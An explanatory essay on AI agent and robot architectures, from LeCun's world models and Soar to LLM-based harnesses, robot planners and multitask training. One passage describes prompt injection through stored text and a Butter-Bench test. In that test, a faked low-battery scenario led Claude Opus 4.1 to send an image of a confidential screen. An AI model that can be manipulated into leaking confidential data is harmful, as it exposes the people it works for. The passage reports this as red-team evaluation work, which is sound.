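In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture that would learn most of what Soar's programmers write. Its six modules, shown in slides he used that April (LeCun 2022), include a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a *world model* that predicts future states, and a cost module that computes the "discomfort" of each state. An actor looks for the actions that lead to the least discomfort, and a short-term memory records states and their costs.

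The sixth module, the *configurator*, is the controller. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it receives a task and prepares the perception, world model, cost and actor modules for that task, possibly by adjusting their parameters. For the milk errand, it might make perception sensitive to fridges and cartons, and make the cost rise with spills and distance from the milk.

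In familiar situations, the actor in LeCun's system would respond directly to the output of perception. In other situations, it would propose a sequence of actions, use the world model to predict the outcome, and improve the sequence before acting. Soar similarly separates rules that settle a choice at once from substates used to look ahead. LeCun also assumed that every module could calculate how a small change in its input would affect the final cost and pass this information back to the modules before it. During training, this would help identify which part to adjust after a failure.

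The proposal left much open. LeCun wanted a hierarchy of world models, with higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail, but *VJEPA* (2026) notes that he gave no concrete objective or algorithm for training one. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) cites criticism that the configurator is underspecified. The paper adds that the architecture has no lasting store of facts with their sources. A new fact, such as the neighbour's power cut, has to go into the world model's weights, which requires retraining, or into a short-term memory that the system later clears.

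Since then, researchers have built several versions of the world model using a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts a compressed summary of the next state instead of every pixel. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one such model, V-JEPA 2-AC, took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated images. Sixteen seconds is still too slow for tasks that need a quick response, such as taking a pan off the heat when butter starts to burn.

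In October 2026 LeCun and his colleagues also showed how to train the hierarchy. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), they tested it on tasks that included steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The top level plans a rough series of positions for the robot, the middle level plans how to reach the first of them, and the lowest level chooses the leg movements. The robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three.

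Part of the improvement comes from how the higher levels measure progress. They discard the position of the legs and keep the robot's place in the maze, so their estimate of the distance to the goal falls steadily along the corridors. At the lowest level, nearly all distant places get the same estimate, which gives the planner little guidance. Even a planner without subgoals did better when it used a higher level's measure of distance.

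This work has no configurator, so the researchers chose the number of levels and the planner's settings themselves. Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, even a third level did badly, probably because the short recordings left too little training data. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to video of real robots and compared the planned arm movements with those of human operators, but no physical robot carried out the plans.

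LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) discusses how a system could reason at very different levels of detail. In it, LeCun, now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, recommends hierarchical models but acknowledges that deciding which level to use for each problem is "a different story". His programme now has a trainable world model and planner, tested mostly in simulation, but the part that would set them up for a new task is still only a proposal.

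### Who wrote the knowledge

Soar has the longest practical record of these designs. Its agents have controlled more than twenty kinds of real robot, and some have run for thirty days without a break. In the 1990s, Soar pilots flew all of the US military's tactical air missions in simulation, communicating in standard military language and changing their missions in flight. These pilots are still the largest systems built in Soar, and the version for aeroplanes, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules.

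People had to write those rules. According to the manual, the architecture can't solve any problem until someone adds knowledge of how to act. Soar can load facts from existing databases, but it doesn't learn general facts automatically. Chunking does add rules automatically, but mainly by compressing reasoning that the system could already do. In the run with the blocks, the new rule meant that Soar didn't have to simulate eighteen sequences again, but without the programmer's rules for looking ahead, Soar would have stayed stuck at the tie. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that a substate may contain guesses as well as deductions, so chunking can also produce new generalisations, though someone still has to supply the rules for guessing.

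Rosie, a Soar agent that has run on several robots, needs less programming because it learns from a teacher. It has learned more than sixty games and puzzles, including Sudoku and tic-tac-toe, from instructions in English. The teacher explains the goal, the legal moves and terms such as "captured", and Rosie generalises from a single lesson. This is real progress towards a system that people can use for tasks its programmers didn't anticipate, but Rosie depends on a lot of built-in knowledge, understands only restricted English and, by Laird's account, doesn't get very far without close guidance.

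Laird graded Soar on fifteen abilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs. He gave it eight passes, including acting in real time and planning ahead, and five partial passes, including language and learning from experience. It failed on two, common sense and a sense of self. He questioned his own marks, because an ability that works in a few tasks may not be broad enough for all of them, and wrote that a harsher judge would lower many of the passes to "partial". After forty years of work on Soar, he thinks it most lacks a way to "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some innate knowledge into an agent that can do many kinds of task.

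Laird doesn't know whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has given it enough knowledge, or because its architecture, including its memories and learning methods, couldn't handle that knowledge. An easier way to produce rules would help answer this question. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes using language models to write Soar's rules from instructions in ordinary language. Other designers have gone further and replaced the controller with a language model.

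## Can a language model act as the operating system?

A language model comes with much of the everyday knowledge that Soar's programmers had to write by hand. It can turn "fetch the milk" into a list of steps and explain what a power cut does to a fridge. But on its own it only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The amount it can take in at once is its *context window*, which developers measure in *tokens*, pieces of text a little shorter than a word. The model keeps nothing of the exchange after it replies, so another program has to save the text and send it again with the next request.

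Several designers have therefore proposed building a kind of computer with the model as its processor. The context window serves as working memory, files and databases as long-term storage, and tools such as a web browser or a robot arm as devices.

### Which part is the operating system?

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, popularised the idea in an introductory talk in November 2023. Willison (2023), on *YouTube*, summarises the idea as a language model at the centre of "a new style of operating system". Datumo's *LLM OS / OpenAI / Andrej Karpathy* (2023) lists the parts of Karpathy's imaginary machine. GPT-4 Turbo is the processor, running at 20 tokens a second, and its context window of 128,000 tokens is the main memory. The disk holds files and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that let a program search text by meaning.

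In an ordinary computer, the processor carries out instructions and the operating system manages programs. Karpathy's sketch gives the model both jobs. AWS Community's *The Rise of the LLM OS* describes the model as the "kernel process"; a kernel is the core of an operating system.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) had the model manage its own memory, choosing what to save and when to search for it, while *AIOS* (2024) left such management to ordinary software. AIOS serves several *agents* at once, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to get a job done. It breaks each agent's request into smaller calls, such as one to the model and one to a tool, and a scheduler queues them. If something interrupts the model partway through an answer, another program handles the interruption. The model in AIOS is a shared processor and does not choose which agent uses it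 next.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) is a framework for describing such designs. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), an agent in this framework has several memories and can take internal actions, such as reasoning or updating a memory, and external ones, such as using a tool. The agent proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one. This is close to Soar's cycle, with a language model in place of the rules.

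CoALA's types of memory come from psychology, but *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* objects that CoALA doesn't specify how they should differ in use. For example, a fact such as "this household keeps its milk in a jug" should stand until something replaces it, while an experience such as "the owner corrected me yesterday" should fade unless it leads to a new habit. CoALA puts both in long-term memory without different rules for updating or forgetting them.

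### How a fact leaves the window and comes back

MemGPT shows most clearly how such a memory works. When Packer and colleagues built it, GPT-4's window held about 8,000 tokens, or some 140 chat messages. MemGPT divides the window into three parts:

- *Instructions* explain the memory system, and the model can't change them.
- The *working context* is a small block of key facts, which the model can edit.
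- The *queue* holds recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the front.

Outside the context window, one database stores every message word for word. Another stores documents and anything else the model saves. An ordinary program, the queue manager, keeps the window from overflowing.

Suppose a household uses such an assistant for several days. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each message takes 50. With the example settings that Packer and colleagues give, this could happen:

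1. *Message 12.* A parent writes that their daughter is allergic to nuts. The model copies this into the working context, where it stays.
2. *Message 30.* A neighbour mentions that the power was off all night. Nobody has asked about food, so the model replies and saves nothing.
3. *Message 92.* The window is 70% full, and the queue manager inserts a warning. The model saves the week's shopping list to a database. The power cut is still only in the queue.
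4. *Message 140.* The window is full. The queue manager removes the oldest 80 messages and produces a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The new one mentions "a chat with the neighbour".
5. *Message 150.* Someone asks whether the milk is all right for breakfast. The model can search the old messages. If it searches for "power", the neighbour's message returns to the end of the queue and the model can warn the family.
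6. If it searches only for "milk", it finds a shopping list and the date on the carton, and it tells them to go ahead.

The neighbour's message still exists in full, but nothing in the window indicates that it matters. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness". Fodor's problem recurs here, because the model has to suspect that the power matters before it can find out that the power failed. Each summary also builds on the last, so a detail that drops out once can return only through a search. Saving less aggressively would leave irrelevant text taking up the window.

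Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full record. The difference mostly reflects access to the record, because a summary may leave out the answer. Access is harder to credit for the results of another test, because the whole list of data fitted into GPT-4's context window. The model had to look up a value in the list, use it to look up a second value, and so on. GPT-4 alone always failed when it needed three more lookups after the first. With MemGPT, it succeeded even when it needed four more, because it could make one search at a time.

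The result still depended on the model. With MemGPT's help, GPT-3.5 answered only 66.9% of the questions about earlier conversations. When searching a large collection of documents, MemGPT often stopped looking through the results too early, although the right document could be far down the list.

Context windows have grown much larger since then, and the household's messages would now fit easily. But long jobs still fill them, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. Designers therefore still compress what they keep. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes HiAgent, a system that groups memories by subgoal. A robot using it could store everything it saw while looking for the fridge as one unit, separate from what it saw while looking for the milk.

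### One model, two scores

Developers call the software around a language model its *harness*. It manages the model's context, memory, tools and repeated calls, so it does much of what an operating system does. In 2026, a set of puzzle games gave an unusually clear measure of how much the harness matters.

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the research organisation ARC Prize. They are abstract, turn-based and come without instructions, so a player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried them before the launch, and people can solve every game. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The human baseline for each level in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

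In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Suppose a block turns left, and the model reasons that blocks probably turn whenever they touch red. At the next step, the model would see the move and a brief note but not its reasoning, so it would have to work out the rule again.

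OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in this result because it sells both the model and the interface it recommends.

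ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. In September 2026 Astra's results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, included the following, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

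| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Better memory lowered the cost of the work and improved the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

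TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no solutions to the games, so Astra had to find them itself. A better harness also can't make up for a weaker model. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in July, but that was on the public games, so the comparison is rough. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% changes both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects.

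The scores therefore suggest that Astra can work out the rules, but can use that ability reliably over a long game only if something preserves its earlier work. ARC Prize switched both memory features on together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The bottom row of the table suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little reasoning to retain.

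Which score is fairer depends on what the test should measure. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write. That is a reasonable test of whether a model can decide what to remember. But the human testers didn't have their thoughts erased after every move, so the adapter score comes from conditions closer to theirs.

A harness can also provide tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, completed every level when it could search a log of its moves and write programs. The developers ran this test themselves on 25 games, the same number as in the public set, so the result may not be comparable with the official score. Extra software also doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a winning competition entry whose best run had all its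 extra software switched off.

Neither of Astra's scores shows how well it would control a robot in a kitchen. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize cites these limits and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### A planner above a faster network

A walking robot may need hundreds of corrections a second to keep its balance, far more than a large language model can produce. Robot designers therefore often use the language model to plan and a smaller, faster network to move the body.

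The "ER" in Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's planner, stands for "embodied reasoning", or reasoning about the physical world. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), it began as a reasoning model and now directs vision-language-action models. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that the planner observes the room, works out the steps and talks to people. A vision-language-action model carries out each step while the planner tracks progress. Google reports tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

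The planner uses the motor network as a tool, much as it would use a search engine. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can also give the planner navigation software or any other function. The planner prepares the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids long pauses. It also has to recognise when a step is finished, such as when a light bulb is tight, so that the robot doesn't move on too early.

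The humanoid robot company Figure connects its networks more closely. In *Helix*, a language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A motor network about a ninetieth of that size positions the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, so it produces about 25 commands for each update from the language model. It uses the latest update until another arrives, and can adjust the hand without waiting if someone moves a cup slightly.

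Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a new third network, which handles balance and contact a thousand times a second and replaced more than 109,000 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's demonstration video, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip. The video shows that the three networks can work together for that long, but not how often they fail.

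Designers don't agree on how much the planner should do. *Harness VLA* (2026) gives the motor network only the steps it does best, which are those that involve difficult contact with objects. A higher-level controller finds the target, moves the arm there and decides when to let go. However, this gives the planner more spatial work, which was a serious weakness in a 2025 test.

### Passing the butter

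*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) tested language models as robot planners. The researchers, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, wanted to measure the planner without the motor network, so they used a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. The robot already had software for mapping, route planning and avoiding obstacles, and the language model chose among simple commands, such as driving, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map and sending a message.

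The goal was to bring someone butter. Each model attempted the whole errand and five parts of it, five times each. In one part, the robot had to use a label about keeping food cold to pick out the bag most likely to contain butter. In another, the user had moved, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Three people controlled the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

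| | Find packages | Pick the bag | Notice absence | Wait for pickup | Plan a route | Whole errand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
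| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The ranking of the models means little, because scores of 40% and 37% differ by only one success in 30 runs. The gap between models and people is much too large to be chance. No model detected in any run that the user had gone. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take it.

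In the route-planning task, the robot could travel at most 4 metres per command. The models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute even Claude's 60% to luck, because failed attempts let the robot drift round a corner. In another run, Claude suspected the right bag but turned for a better look, lost its bearings and gave up. Its vision was good enough for the task, but it couldn't combine what it saw with its own position.

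Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robots, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't prove that the robot training was useless, because ER 1.5 may have been based on Flash, a smaller version of Gemini. Google hadn't disclosed the base model, but ER 1.5 ran at a speed similar to Flash's.

All these models are now more than a year old. Newer models had no trouble with navigation in Artificial Analysis's warehouse test, so spatial planning has probably improved, but the test didn't measure whether they would notice a missing person. Google has also tested its newer planner, ER 2, with a person controlling the robot's movements, which helps separate planning mistakes from errors in movement. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 consistently outperformed ER 1.6 in this setup and with real and simulated motor networks.

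Some researchers have gone further and let a general-purpose model direct the robot's movements itself. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra did this without any robot training and succeeded in 38.7% of the tasks that depended on memory. The harness kept images from only the last two turns, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to the model and how much to the harness, as with the Standard score on ARC-AGI-3.

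### An unreliable processor

An ordinary processor almost never adds two numbers wrongly, so programmers can build on it without checking every result. A language model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. On a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks, two leading models did most of the work but usually left something wrong. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a pass rate of 40% in November, and its runs got 80.9% of the way to a complete solution on average. In the September list, GPT-6 Astra passed 28%, with 82.2% completion.

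Defenders of the design can answer that good controllers correct mistakes. MemGPT checks the form of each command before running it and sends any error message back to the model. This catches a malformed search but not a search for the wrong word. Google's planner tries to catch the second kind of mistake by watching the robot. By Google's figures, ER 2 finds the moment when a key event happens with 91.3% accuracy and is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for placing a cup on a shelf, but perhaps not for filling a cup. It identifies which of five stages of a task a video frame shows 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the errors may be only one stage off, but a planner still can't rely on this signal to notice most failures, as the controller in the milk errand was assumed to do.

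Permissions are a harder problem. MemGPT joins the instructions, stored facts and messages into a single string before the model reads them, so a sentence in a stored document can work as a command. Attacks that exploit this are called *prompt injection*, and Karpathy's talk covered them in 2023. Sharrock and colleagues found a weakness that needed no hidden command. They made it appear to Claude Opus 4.1 that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. Claude sent one, possibly without recognising that the screen was confidential.

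The best reply is to give this job to ordinary software. AIOS has a separate access manager, and a robot can have a fixed program that stops the arm when a person comes close, whatever the language model has written. This makes the system safer, but the model is then no longer the whole operating system. A fixed program can't judge every case either, since whether a picture is confidential depends on what it shows.

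### Notes instead of skills

When Soar resolves an impasse, it adds a rule that applies automatically the next time. A language model in a harness may save a note about what worked, but its weights stay the same, so it has to find and reread the note before each use. If the search fails, the model has to solve the problem again.

Saved programs partly answer this objection. In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could write and run code while it played the ARC games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared the predictions with what happened. Once such a program works, the model can run it without working out the method again, so the program is closer to a skill than to a note about one.

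But Astra built a new set of tools for each game. Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for its 25 games, or about 29 per game. These results show that a model can build up useful methods during one task, but they don't show that it improves from one task to the next. A harness could save every script permanently, but the model would then have to find the right one among thousands.

Saved code is also less useful for physical skills. A planner can save the instruction "hold the carton more gently", but if the motor network can't grip gently, the saved instruction won't give it that ability.

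### What text leaves out

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner in Gemini Robotics accepts text, images, video and audio, but can send its decisions only as text. An instruction like "Pick up the carton" doesn't specify where the fingers should go or how easily the cardboard bends. Information is also lost between the arm and the planner. The planner can process video of the robot lifting a carton, but an empty carton looks much like a full one, so a developer would have to supply the weight as text.

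The motor network makes up for some of this because it has its own view of the carton. The planner only needs to identify the goal, as a person does when asking someone to pass the milk. Butter-Bench also shows that a narrow channel doesn't explain every failure. People given the same maps, photographs and simple commands as the models scored 95%. However, that robot had no hands, so the result doesn't show whether text is enough for tasks that involve touch.

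Helix has two networks, a planner and a motor network. Instead of text, the planner sends the motor network a *latent vector*, a list of numbers whose meaning the networks learn during training. This list can carry distinctions that would be awkward to put into words. Figure trained the networks together, so errors in the robot's movements also changed what the planner sent.

The disadvantage is that people can't read the vector. If a robot brings the wrong bowl, an engineer can check whether a text instruction named the right one, but can't check Helix's numbers for a mistake as easily. Using text also lets Google's planner direct any motor network that accepts it. Figure can't simply replace half of Helix with another company's network, because the new half wouldn't have learned what the numbers mean.

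## Can one network trained on everything do without a controller?

Figure trained Helix's networks together. Designers can go further and train one network on seeing, talking, planning and moving, in the hope that it also learns when to use each. If it does, nobody has to build a scheduler, a blackboard or rules for breaking ties.

The best-known argument for leaving such things to training is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Looking back on 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project, the available computation hardly changes, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available,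 and general methods gain the most from it.

Harpy beat Hearsay-II even though Harpy's designers had fixed more of their system in advance, but the contest was short and ran on the computers of the 1970s. In later decades, speech systems trained on recordings replaced both designs.

A more serious difficulty is that a robot needs data as well as computation, and nobody has a stock of recorded arm movements comparable to the text on the internet. The argument also favours learned structure over hand-built structure, and a learned system can still have several parts. It counts against Soar's 8,000 hand-written rules for pilots, but not against a separate controller that designers train.

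### When practice at one task spoils another

A network learns by changing its weights in small steps. For each task, the *loss* measures how badly the network is doing, and the *gradient* lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Call the gradients of two tasks g₁ and g₂. A small step of size s along the negative gradient of task 1 changes the loss of task 2 by about

−s × (g₁ · g₂)

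The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, practice at task 1 also improves task 2.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with gradients (1, 2) for task 1 and (2, −1.5) for task 2. The dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step of size 0.1 on task 1 raises task 2's loss by 0.1. The conflict is over the second weight, which has to fall for task 1 and rise for task 2. The same formula gives the effect of the other possible steps:

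| Step taken on | Change in task 1's loss | Change in task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Task 2 only | +0.1 | −0.625 |
| Both (gradients added) | −0.4 | −0.525 |

When the network trains on both tasks at once, it improves at both, only a little more slowly than it would at either alone. If it learned task 2 first and now trains only on task 1, it may get worse at task 2 with every step, and nothing corrects this. Researchers call this *forgetting*. It is the main problem with adding skills later. The usual remedy is to keep mixing in the old examples, so each new skill takes more training to add.

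Mixing tasks in training doesn't always work. If task 2's gradient were six times as large, a joint step would mostly follow it and raise task 1's loss by 0.1. Training may therefore need to limit the influence of the task with the largest gradient.

### A router that learns

One way to reduce interference is to let different inputs use different weights. In a *mixture of experts*, some layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small *router*. The router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) describes a language model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. The model has about 47 billion weights but uses about 13 billion for each token.

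The router learns from the same loss as the rest of the network, so it is a controller that nobody had to program. Its control is very limited, because it only chooses experts for each token in each layer and can't check whether an expert's output was good or whether the whole task is going to plan. The experts also aren't skills in the ordinary sense, so a robot built this way would have no chopping expert for the router to choose. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern, although the choice of expert did show some relation to syntax.

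Routers also need help from designers. Experts that get more tokens improve faster, and the router may then send them even more, so designers commonly add a penalty for uneven use.

### Early generalists

Gato, which Reed and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was the simplest version of the idea. One network with 1.2 billion weights could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Gato learned many of these skills by imitating specialist programs, and it often performed worse than they did. It showed that one network can hold many skills, but not that the skills improve one another. Its tests scored each skill separately.

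PaLM-E (Driess and colleagues, 2023), from Google, gave better evidence of positive transfer. It was a language model that also took in camera images. It planned better for three kinds of robot when it trained on all their data, plus general images and text, than when it trained on one robot's data alone. It also managed a few new combinations, such as directing a robot to push red blocks to a coffee cup, though no demonstration had included both. Forgetting depended heavily on size. The smallest version lost about 87% of its ability to generate language during this training, while the largest, with 562 billion weights, lost about 4%. PaLM-E still gave its decisions as text, and separate motor policies carried them out.

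Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. A small network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than laboratories' own methods when those laboratories had little data. It did worse than a network trained on a single laboratory's data when that laboratory had plenty, and only a much larger network overcame this. The larger network also transferred skills between types of robot, and succeeded at those skills about three times as often as a version trained without the other robots' data. In both projects, joint training seems to have harmed larger networks less.

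### Toyota's comparison

These results are hard to compare because the generalist and the specialist often differed in more than their training tasks. The Toyota Research Institute ran a more controlled test in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, then compared it with single-task networks of the same design in 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the people running the robot did not know which network was controlling it.

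Without further training, the general network could do many tasks but did not consistently beat the specialists. After *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on one task, it usually did beat them, and it coped better when conditions changed. It also learned new tasks with a fifth to a third of the data a specialist needed. Skills learned together were therefore mainly useful as a starting point for learning a single skill. The study provides little evidence about composition, because each new task came with its own demonstrations.

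### From π0.5 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence has taken the single-network approach furthest on household tasks. The company reported that its π0.5 model, from April 2025, could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. In the first phase of training, nearly 98% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, so most of what the model learned had to transfer. The network first wrote the next subtask in words and then produced the movement, so it served as both the planner and the motor network.

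For harder tasks, the company went back to specialized models. In November 2025 it trained versions of π\*0.6 by trial and error, each for a single task such as making espresso, and in December it fine-tuned its latest model to attempt Holson's challenges.

The newest named model, π0.7, is meant to make such specialists unnecessary. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one network of about 5 billion weights on data from many robots, videos of people, and images and text from the web. Without any task-specific training, it was about as successful as the π\*0.6 specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it was faster at laundry and boxes. It also closely matched fine-tuned specialists at six other tasks, including peeling vegetables and taking out the rubbish.

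However, π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialists at work, and a version trained without any recordings of earlier models did significantly worse on all the tasks that Ai and colleagues checked. One network can evidently learn skills that others learned separately, but it is less clear whether π0.7 would have reached the same standard without the specialists. π0.7 also had a newer design and different data from the specialists, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of learning skills together, whereas Toyota's comparison did.

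Demonstrations in varied data can conflict. If half the demonstrators reach round the juice on the left and half on the right, a robot whose network averages them will knock it over. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, its prompt specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained eight networks to fold T-shirts and shorts, using anything from the best 30% of the human demonstrations to all of them. With labels, the robot kept improving as they added worse demonstrations, whereas the extra data could make it worse without them.

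Variety was also valuable in itself. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth did.

The network has some hand-built protection against interference. A part with 4 billion weights handles images and language, and a smaller "action expert" produces movements. The action expert can read everything in the larger part, but its gradients can't change the larger part's weights. The larger part learns about movement from a separate, more stable training signal. Unlike the experts in Mixtral, the action expert has a fixed job and isn't selected by a router.

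### New tasks, with a coach

Some of π0.7's skills did transfer to a robot that had not been used to teach them. Nobody had collected laundry data on a pair of large industrial arms called the UR5e, but π0.7 folded T-shirts with them in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators steering the same arms by remote control succeeded in 80.6%. It was also their first time folding shirts with these arms. π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically towards the cloth, which suits the larger arms better than the tilted approach that people often used when steering the smaller robots in the training data.

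Combining skills was harder. The robot data contained no recording of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. π0.7 could not do this when just asked to cook the potato, a job that takes several stages and up to five minutes, but it could when a human coach talked it through steps such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues then used the coach's instructions to fine-tune a copy of π0.7 that gives instructions instead of moving the arm. With this copy giving the instructions, the robot did roughly as well on five new tasks as it had with a human coach.

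This is real composition, because the robot combined available movements in a new order, but it needed a controller to do so. The full system has one network that chooses the next subtask and another that moves the arm. It can also use a third, which generates a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. A short program written by people requests a new picture whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Training supplied most of the controller's knowledge, as Sutton's argument would suggest, but the designers still decided to include a controller.

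Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They admit that with so much data, it is hard to establish that a task or pairing is new. Similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and a recording of something else may contain a related movement. They reply that recombining familiar pieces is what composition means. That is a fair answer if the robot only needs to cook the potato, but it leaves open how the robot would do with an appliance unlike anything in its data.

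### A shared workspace that nobody designed

Language models are a purer test of whether training can create coordination. Claude, for example, can do geography, verse and arithmetic, but its developers gave it no blackboard for passing results between these skills. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something that serves the same purpose.

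At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The list at the last layer determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the list at a middle layer, h_ℓ, would affect the final list, h_final, at that token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a middle-layer list by J_ℓ gives an estimate of its usual effect on the final list. The model's ordinary output step can then turn this estimate into a ranking of words. The highest-ranked words are those that the middle-layer list tends to make the model more likely to say, even if the model never says them in this case. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the *Jacobian lens* and the set of representations it finds the *J-space*.

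In one test, the researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

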